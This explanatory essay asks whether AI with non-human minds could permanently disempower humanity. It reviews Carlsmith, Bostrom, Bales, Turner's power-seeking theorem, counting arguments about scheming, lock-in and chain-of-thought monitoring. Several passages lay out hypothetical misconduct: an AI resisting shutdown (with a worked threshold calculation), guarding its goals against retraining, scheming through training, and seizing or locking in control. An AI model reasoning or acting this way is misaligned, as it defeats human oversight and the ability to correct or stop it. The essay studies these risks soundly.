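# Whether AI with non-human minds could permanently disempower humanity

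## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do grave harm and how to prevent it, argue that future AI systems will have minds unlike human ones and could permanently take power from people. Worry about controlling machines is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. A newer objection is based on how today's leading systems are made. They are language models, which learn by predicting an enormous body of mostly human writing, so they seem unlikely to have alien minds.

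The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a non-human mind, one whose concepts, motives or ways of reasoning differ from those people share.
2. Such a mind will want or do things that people would reject.
3. It will be able to take power, or will inherit it.
4. People will not be able to undo the loss.

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. For instance, a non-human mind may do no harm, and a harmful one may be too weak to matter, or may hold power for a decade and then lose it. The probability of the conclusion is therefore the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four steps, given the earlier ones, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion.

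*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known argument of this kind. Its six premises run from the feasibility of building powerful planning systems by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) breaks the argument down in much the same way. Both require an AI system to be misaligned, meaning that it fails to try to do what is right by human standards, but neither requires it to have a non-human mind. Many recognisably human motives, such as ambition, would count as misalignment. So if the claim about non-human minds were false, there would be one less reason to expect misaligned AI, but other reasons would remain.

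In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask how humanity might survive. They examine an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise could be false because scientific barriers or a ban on research keep AI from becoming that powerful. The second could be false because powerful systems have goals that rule out destroying humanity, or because people reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. People who hope that human training data will keep AI safe are relying on its goals, while those who hope that readable reasoning will do so are relying on detection.

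What a system can do and what it will do are separate questions, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully, and adds a third factor, the access and permissions that people give it. A model that breaks into a test network on instruction has shown that it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. A model that tries to switch off its monitoring and bungles the attempt has shown a bad propensity and little skill. The report's judgement that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss of control rests on evidence from before December 2025 and is already dated, but the distinction still holds. In this argument, a system's motive is whatever goal best predicts its choices across many situations, so saying that it "wants" something does not imply that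 it has feelings.

### What it would mean to lose power

Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide their collective future, whether or not they survive. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) begins his account of this loss by distinguishing two senses of power. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to achieve one's ends is the ability to do a broad range of things, above all to build a good life.

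A basketball coach has power over the team without disempowering anyone, because the players consent and benefit. Bales uses "domination" for cases where power over others is illegitimate, and "incapacitation" for cases where people's power to feed themselves, form friendships and lead meaningful lives is undermined. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is the loss the definition above refers to.

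The two senses of power matter because only domination, by definition, has a loser. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power concerns power to achieve ends, since money, technology and the like help with almost any goal. If AI systems gain that kind of power, it doesn't follow that people will lose power. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes more powerful, and so do the patients.

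Bales sees two ways to repair the argument. First, AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works best if the systems are strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance, and if force serves them better than trade. Second, AI systems might gather so many resources that too little is left for anyone else, which requires no interest in controlling people. Both routes become much more dangerous when a system's goals have no limit in time or scale. A trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, is more dangerous than one that advises on a single trade within the next minute. Bales finds the case for expecting such unlimited goals speculative, and leans towards scepticism about a takeover.

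People could also lose the power to achieve their ends without anyone gaining power over them. Bales mentions, and then sets aside, a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand or steer. For example, thousands of AI systems in a country might set prices, route electricity, draft contracts and allocate loans, each following its owner's instructions. Parliament would still meet, but no one could foresee what a new law would do once all those systems had adjusted to it. After a few years, the votes would no longer affect anything the voters cared about, even though nobody had given an order that anyone else had to obey.

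The third step therefore has to include inheriting power as well as taking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through a series of small decisions that each look sensible and save time or money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) adds a feedback loop in which companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and spend some of the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In this account, no AI system needs to plot or even have a particularly strange mind.

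Humanity could be disempowered without going extinct. Carlsmith compares this future to the present position of chimpanzees, which are still alive but whose fate depends on what humans do. Bales points out that extinction would almost certainly end human influence, and that a civilisation run by systems with no concern for people would lack one of the main safeguards against extinction, which is that the people who now make the decisions mostly want humanity to continue. At the mild extreme, Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends partly on whether it would be bad.

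A loss is permanent if nothing people could do would later reverse it. This is stricter than the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. Bales notes that domination could be temporary, ending when the AI no longer has anything to gain or fear from people. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure and that people will contain the damage, then respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, describes a dependence that becomes harder to reverse over time, as essential services come to rely on AI so completely that removing it would risk collapse, and people forget the skills they would need to take over again. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are.

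### Three ways for a mind to be non-human

"Non-human" can refer to a system's concepts, to its motives or to the way it reasons.

The clearest hint that AI has different concepts from humans comes from its failures. Programs that play Go at a superhuman level have lost to opponents that researchers trained to exploit them, and Bales cites that work as a case of AI failing in ways that humans never would. Plausibly, such a program never had the human concept of a safe group of stones, only something that matched it in ordinary games. The failure doesn't prove this, since a person can have the right concept and still blunder.

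The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which training produced an unintended motive. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin in the same spot. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded collecting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned the second goal, which nobody intended.

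Non-human reasoning might use no words. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe research models that reason in activations, the numbers inside a network while it runs, and can bypass written language entirely. Developers have a reason to want this, because putting every thought into words is slow. At the time of the paper, no company had confirmed using such a design in a leading model.

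Each of these can differ without the others. A model could reason in streams of numbers about ordinary things, such as rent and loyalty, and have motives that anyone would recognise. It could also share every human concept but have a motive as odd as the coin agent's. The second combination matters because a system trying to mislead people would need to understand well how they think.

### How developers make a language model

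A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, the first stage, developers show the network a vast quantity of mostly human text and have it predict what comes next. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network forms whichever internal features help it predict, without developers writing concepts into it. Since the text is about things like shops, quarrels and proofs, features that track those things presumably help a good deal.

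The model is later trained with reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores reflect what human raters prefer, while others come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs or the sum is right. An automatic check of this kind doesn't measure how the model reached its result. A score can also fail to measure what it was meant to. In one experiment the report describes, training on people's ratings taught AI systems to persuade the raters more often, but their answers were right no more often than before.

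Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. The report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and is dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube". A reasoning model wrote down a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The text appears to show how the model reached its answer.

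### Legible, faithful and monitorable

It is harder to tell whether they really are watching it. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four rivers is the longest, and a model correctly picks A. Then someone adds a note saying that a retired surveyor is certain the answer is C, and the model picks C. In its chain of thought, the model discusses the four rivers in clear English, misjudges one of the lengths and arrives at C without mentioning the surveyor.

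This chain of thought is legible, because a person can read and follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 by whether a typical reader without tools could follow the text, even if the reasoning is poor. But the text is not faithful, because it does not report what caused the answer. If the model had written a private shorthand that amounted to "surveyor, so C", the text would have been faithful but barely legible.

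The model is monitorable if an observer can tell what it is doing from its chain of thought or its actions, so monitorability depends on who the observer is and what they can see. Here, an observer who sees the note and the answer has a decent chance, because the model's error is the one the note suggested, but an observer who sees only the chain of thought has almost no chance. If the model did report following the surveyor, but only deep in a long technical digression, a hurried observer might miss the report even though it was faithful.

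Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran a version of this test. They told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and on 48 questions it switched from a correct answer to the expert's. A second AI, acting as monitor, correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. Most of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but this was not enough to show faithfulness, because the team could not establish that the mentions matched what had happened inside the network.

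In a separate test on computer security, Li and colleagues gave a jury of AI judges the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. For one of the models, the jury's verdict on the quality of the analysis matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury judged badly despite having all the information it needed, so a monitor's failure is not in itself a sign that the reasoning was unfaithful.

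Davies and Bearman treat these properties as conditions that must all hold: the model must need its written reasoning for hard problems, the text must be readable and faithful, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something that watching the actions alone would miss. These are sensible things to check, and checking them is pressing now that OpenAI has reported a substantial drop in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model. But the list is probably too strict about faithfulness. As the river case shows, a monitor can catch a model whose text is incomplete, provided that enough of the truth appears somewhere the monitor can look.

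Skeptics reply that a model trained on human writing learns human concepts, because the writing is about them. They add that a reasoning model writes out its reasoning in words that people can read.

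## 1984 to 2014: the argument that machine minds would be unlike ours

The idea that a machine's mind could differ greatly from a human one is decades older than language models, and it was not originally a warning. In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a survey of everything that could count as a mind. Each point in the "space" stands for one way a mind could work, and similar designs lie close together. As the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds*, it includes the animals that have lived on Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

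According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman envisioned researchers both recording what different minds can do and exploring which designs for the software inside a mind could explain those abilities. Sloman expected the space of minds to have many gaps, rather than a single line between things with minds and things without, or a smooth scale from dim to clever. A distinction in his later paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* suggests what a gap might look like. A simple control loop, such as a thermostat, compares a reading with a target and keeps no record of having done so. A system that stores descriptions of its own earlier states can detect that it is getting no closer to solving a problem, which a thermostat could not do however accurate it became.

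Human minds occupy only one region of this space because evolution produced a vast number of designs, each suited to a particular way of life. Sloman thinks that a bacterium, a bee, a baboon and a newborn baby may each have a different sort of consciousness. Artificial designs should vary even more because they face fewer constraints. For instance, an engineer doesn't have to grow a machine from a single cell or keep it fed. Sloman wanted researchers to stop treating the adult human mind as the only model, and his argument included no prediction that other minds would be dangerous.

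Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group in California, applied the idea to AI risk. The chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book published in 2008, describes a map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. The rest of the map represents all other possible minds.

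The chapter also explains why humans are so alike. Suppose an organ needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour any of the genes for its role in the organ. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all of it. People differ in the details but share the same basic emotions and even the facial expressions for them. AI designs need not share a common ancestry, and Yudkowsky suggests that any two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

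People find it hard to keep in mind that a machine could think differently from them, because they predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, yet when they retold stories about God, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and they made the same mistake, though less strongly. So the feeling that a clever machine would surely see reason, or resent its makers, is poor evidence about the machine.

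### A trillion bits

Yudkowsky estimated the number of possible minds in a 2008 essay, which members of the forum LessWrong later reread together in *Seq Rerun The Design Space of Minds in General*. The estimate covers only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so a string of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ forms, and a trillion bits allow 2 to the power of a trillion, a number about 301 billion digits long. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits. Almost none of these strings describes a mind, but if only one in every 10 to the power of a billion did, there would still be about 10 to the power of 300 billion minds.

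Because a single exception refutes a claim about all possible minds, it is hard to believe that every highly intelligent mind would value human life. It is easy to believe that some possible mind would cover the Earth with machines for calculating pi, since one example is enough to make that true.

A claim about all minds can still be true, however many kinds of mind are possible. Mathematics guarantees some such claims. For example, no computer program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. But because the space of possible minds is large, anyone who makes a claim about all of them needs a similarly strong reason. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes only that the answer to most questions about what AI would do may depend on its design.

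Pessimists also have to justify claims about every possible mind, such as "all advanced AI will turn on people" or "safe AI is impossible". Yudkowsky rejects the claim that safe AI is impossible because it covers all minds, including human ones, and some humans are nice. In the chapter, he is as critical of storytellers who announce that AIs will attack with robot armies as of those who announce that AIs will cure cancer. He sees the practical task as choosing a particular design with good reason to expect that it will do good.

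The size of the space of possible minds also doesn't indicate which minds people will build. Most strings of a million letters are gibberish, but libraries contain very little gibberish because authors don't choose letters at random. One participant in *Seq Rerun The Design Space of Minds in General* similarly distinguished all possible AIs from the ones people could invent in the near term. The participant thought it was an interesting question whether those near-term AIs would overlap much with the minds that evolution can produce, but saw no compelling argument on either side.

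### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, narrowed the discussion to two properties of a mind, its intelligence and its final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." Orthogonal here means that neither property determines the other. Bostrom restates the thesis more cautiously, saying that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal.

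The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and kindness. Such skill can serve any purpose. A route planner, for example, will find the quickest way to a bank whether the driver means to deposit money or rob it. Bostrom's own examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi.

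The hedge "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do little to weaken the thesis, because none of them gives a highly intelligent system a reason to care about people.

A more serious doubt from moral philosophy is that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them to act on them. A superintelligent machine would then presumably discover these facts and become good. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but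 the man might still be an excellent planner, who moves his dental surgery to a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this defence weakens the case for catastrophe. In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" (2021), they argue that the case needs two premises, which rely on different notions of intelligence. The first premise is that AI will outgrow human control. General intelligence makes this plausible, since it is the broad ability that put humans in charge of the planet, but it includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only the narrower skill of finding means to ends. A machine with just the narrow skill might be unable to take over, while one with the broad ability might decide against its goal. If so, the two premises can't be combined to argue for catastrophe.

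The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year that a machine could be capable of reflecting on its goals without being disposed to change them. It would judge any proposed change by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky had illustrated this with a pill that makes people enjoy committing murder. A person who doesn't want anyone to die will refuse the pill, however well they understand what it does. A second reply is that the abilities that matter for taking power, such as writing software, raising money and persuading people, seem to be means to ends. A machine could have all of them and never ask whether its goal was worthwhile.

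These replies are convincing within limits. Müller and Cannon show that we can't assume a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's will keep one fixed goal, and Bostrom accepts that people sometimes change their final goals willingly, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to become a parent. But a machine that revises its goals may not revise them in humanity's favour. To defend the hopeful conclusion, one would have to show that reflection leads very different minds to the same morality, and the trillion-bit example makes such claims about all minds hard to believe.

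### Different goals, the same subgoals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that much of a machine's behaviour is predictable even if it could have almost any goal, because most goals give it reasons to do some of the same things. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and wrote that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In Yampolskiy's list of these drives, a machine will try to improve itself, be rational, preserve its goals, avoid fooling itself with counterfeit success, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and protect itself.

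The instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* holds that some subgoals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom describes five such subgoals. He dislikes calling them "drives" because the thesis is about agents having good reasons to pursue something, as most people have to file a tax return, though hardly anyone has a drive to file one.

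1. **Self-preservation.** A machine whose only goal is to count the sand on Boracay need not value its own existence. But if its operators switch it off halfway through, the count will probably never be finished, so it has a reason to stay on.
2. **Keeping its final goals.** If the operators retrain the machine to count seashells, the sand will go uncounted. By the standard of its present goal, that is a loss. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom considers this more basic than survival, because any copy with the same goal will do the job.
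3. **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning means fewer mistakes in the count and better plans for getting it done.
4. **Better technology.** Faster sensors and cheaper robots would count more sand for the same cost.
5. **Acquiring resources.** Energy, materials and computers can serve almost any purpose, including backups and defences.

Even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek more resources. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them, because each count makes it very slightly more certain that it has succeeded. It has no reason to stop unless recounting has some downside or it has something better to do.

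Bostrom acknowledges that the subgoals don't follow from every goal or in every situation. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to be intelligent itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. A machine competing with others of similar power may use up more resources by expanding than it gains, so the case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a machine with no serious rivals.

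Whether resisting shutdown serves a machine's goal depends on how much power it has. Suppose the sand counter detects that its operators are about to switch it off. If it complies, there is a 20% chance that someone else will finish the count. If it resists and wins, it has a 90% chance of finishing, but if it resists and loses, the operators will scrap the project. Resisting is the better plan only if its chance of winning is above 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 22%. A machine with a 10% chance of winning should therefore comply, while one with the same goal and a 50% chance should resist.

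Bostrom warns that a machine may cooperate for as long as cooperation helps it to calculate pi, then turn on people once it expects to calculate more digits without them. People could get in its way, and they are also made of matter that it could use. This argument is the main link between a machine's strange motives and humanity's loss of power. The link is weaker than it first appears because, as Bales points out, a machine can gain power without anyone else losing it. For people to lose out, the machine's goal has to compete with human interests, and the machine has to be strong enough to expect to gain from a conflict.

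### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book in which Bostrom developed these ideas, stresses that the thesis concerns what someone could program. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal. The 2012 paper does make one claim about likelihood, that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. That seems right if a programmer has to write the goal down, since pi has a short definition and human welfare doesn't. It's much less clear for a system that learns its goals in training, because nobody writes those goals down.

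One could try to fill the gap by counting possible goals. Very few of the final goals a machine might have involve human welfare, and a great many would give it a reason to seek power. By this reasoning, a machine will probably have one of the dangerous goals.

But the number of possible minds depends on what one counts as a different mind. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind with a favourite number, copying it, adding one to the copy's favourite number, and repeating the process. If the original were a kindly librarian, this would produce infinitely many kindly librarians. The proof shows that the space of minds is infinite, but it provides no evidence that a typical mind is alien.

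Counting possibilities also ignores the process that selects among them. Yudkowsky observes that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms of a Toyota Corolla would make a working car. Toyota's factories still routinely produce working cars because engineers aim for them. Similarly, according to *Counting Arguments and AI*, calculations that treat every protein as a separate lucky accident go wrong because evolution reuses and modifies existing parts. For example, hands and feet have much the same bones in a different arrangement, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike.

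In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used this point to attack the argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which behave well in training only to gain power later. According to that argument, many different goals would lead a system to scheme, and comparatively few would make it sincerely do what its developers want. Belrose and Pope answered that the same logic would prove that neural networks cannot learn. A network that fits its training examples perfectly could do almost anything with new ones, and nearly all of those possibilities are wrong.

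Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs and now sees 100 new ones. Of the 2^100 ways to label them, only about one in 65 quadrillion gets 90 or more right. If every labelling were equally likely, a network would almost never do this well. In practice networks often do, because training strongly favours some patterns. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible goals gives no reason to expect scheming.

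Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied that they should have counted the settings of a network's connections, not the behaviours those settings produce. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks learn. It doesn't settle whether more of the settings that do well in training produce schemers or sincere helpers. Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* (2023) had examined the argument in detail, relied on a looser version. He argued that many kinds of goal would lead a system to scheme and nobody has shown that training weeds them out, so scheming deserves to be taken seriously even though no exact probability follows.

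Belrose and Pope seem right that counting possible goals is, by itself, very weak evidence about which goals an AI will have. Hubinger largely concedes this in his reply, where he also relies on facts about how networks learn. But their objection only removes one reason to expect bad motives, and doesn't show that motives will be good. The coin agent got its unintended goal from its training, and researchers could see that it had gone wrong without counting possible minds. Whether more capable systems will go wrong in the same way depends on what their training rewards and on what they have learned before that training starts.

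## 2014 to 2025: how a loss of power could become permanent

An AI with harmful goals would still have to gain power over people and then keep it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how both could happen quickly. If one project's AI got far enough ahead of every rival, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take complete control of the world. It could use this advantage to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any challenge from inside or outside.

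How long a lead one AI project needs to defeat its rivals depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If AI's capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, which is probably not enough to defeat the rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. Bostrom took the fast case seriously partly because an AI could work on improving itself.

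A singleton could be a machine, a tyranny, a world democracy, or a set of global rules with the means to enforce them. It could end arms races that states can't end on their own, but a bad singleton would be as hard to remove as a good one.

### Why it might last

Every human regime so far has ended or changed, so anyone who expects an AI's rule to be permanent has to explain what would be different. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky admitted that this part of his own argument about AI was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later developed the argument at length in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task at least as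 well and as cheaply as any human.

A feature of the long-term future is locked in once it has gone from open to very unlikely to change. *What is lock-in?* records Riedel's own definition, which connects this to Bostrom's idea: if an AI singleton's values never change, they are locked in.

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why states have lost power or changed course. The first is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it. Second, rulers grow old and die, and their successors may want something else. Third, new technology can favour new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Fourth, soldiers and officials may rebel, or stand aside while others do.

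An AI singleton could escape all four. It would have no foreign rivals. It would not age, and copies of it in many places would survive any single accident or assassination. Once it was dominant, a new invention would be unlikely to help a weak faction overtake it. An army of machines that shared its goal would not change sides.

The absence of ageing may matter less than one would expect. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. No longer needing human supporters is probably the bigger change, because people can't bring down a ruler by withdrawing help the ruler doesn't need.

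To lock in its values, the singleton would also have to keep the same goals for a million years. Writing preserves only an outline of what people wanted, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored AI mind could answer such questions. Computers can also preserve it almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of some part of the goal has a 1% chance of an error in any year, and the system repairs the copies annually. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with five, about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far apart.

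Copying protects an AI's goals better in storage than in use, because an AI in use has to keep learning. If its values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, what it learns could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and asking fresh copies of the original to judge hard cases. A sufficiently cautious institution could even halt progress in philosophy to keep its AI systems from reasoning their way to new values.

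They consider the arguments about copying and self-defence solid, but are less sure that anyone could build AI that faithfully pursues a chosen goal without ever drifting. They argue that lock-in is feasible and mostly don't address how likely it is. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring encounters with aliens.

But people could lose power permanently without any values being locked in. AI rulers with quite different goals might overthrow one another every decade and still never return power to people. Only the difference in strength between AI and people has to last, and that seems easier to maintain than a precise goal.

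### A theorem about seeking power

Bostrom gave informal reasons for expecting machines with very different goals to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of this claim.

Imagine a robot at a fork in a corridor. If it goes left, it enters a room and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it can choose any one of three rooms to stay in for ever. Each room gives a reward drawn at random from the same range. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a robot that always makes the best choice will go right three times in four, even if it doesn't value having options for their own sake.

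The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 orders. The highest reward is on the left in six of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for a much larger class of situations. Roughly, if one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of reward favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

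They define power as the ability to achieve many ends, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible rewards. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot confined to the left-hand room can expect 0.5, and one that can pick the best of three rooms can expect 0.75. Going right therefore gives the robot more power.

Being shut down leads to a single end state. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only "game over", while one that survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards to the outcomes, the best policy is to stay alive, even though hardly any of those ways resemble the game's real scoring.

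The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including that agents always act optimally and that the world has a finite number of states. The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to choose the left-hand room or the corridor on the right. The theorem also counts all arrangements of reward equally, though developers don't choose rewards at random. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting possible goals applies here too.

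Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), relaxes the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision-maker that can be steered towards different outcomes by changing a setting, even if it doesn't always find the best option. But in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner applies the prediction to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The coin agent's unintended goal shows how that condition can fail. The theorem is good evidence that power is useful for most goals, but much weaker evidence that a particular trained system will seek it.

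### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated how likely the whole sequence of events was. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column, which is not Carlsmith's, shows whether each premise depends on AI being non-human.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Would a non-human mind make it likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% | No |
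| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | No |
| 3. Such AI is much harder to build without unintended power-seeking than with it, and the flawed kind still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Yes |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Slightly |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Slightly |
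| 6. This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | Yes |

None of the six premises requires a non-human mind, but such a mind would matter most for the third, since strange motives are presumably harder to predict and correct than familiar ones. Unfamiliar reasoning might make the fourth and fifth a little more likely by delaying people's response. The sixth depends on what the AIs would do once in power. If they shared most human values, they might preserve much of what people care about. Carlsmith puts the sixth premise at 95% but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

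He gives reasons to doubt each step. Collections of specialised programs might do most useful tasks, which would weaken the incentive to build systems that plan. Training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. Companies and governments have good reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, which would cost roughly as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. The world might still "get its act together" after such a disaster, though he thinks the situation would look dire by then.

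Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for each premise with it. Doubling the third premise to 80% would have been enough to bring the product above 10%. Raising the first two to 100% would have brought it to only 9.9%.

Multiplying many probabilities can also mislead, because splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the answer. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, and even six premises at 90% each give only 53%. Catastrophe could also arrive by a route that doesn't fit the premises, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that. He warns, too, that the people he discusses AI with most are mostly worried about it already. His figure is best read as a record of which premises he doubts.

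### Losing power without a takeover

Carlsmith counts only cases in which AI systems seek power that people didn't mean them to have. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if AI systems don't seek it. They observe that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or going on strike. These institutions also need people to keep them running, so they can't neglect people entirely. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens when institutions don't need people.

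In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the money will go elsewhere, and companies will produce for whoever has it. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose business to those that don't. People will also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon replace, which will speed up the replacement.

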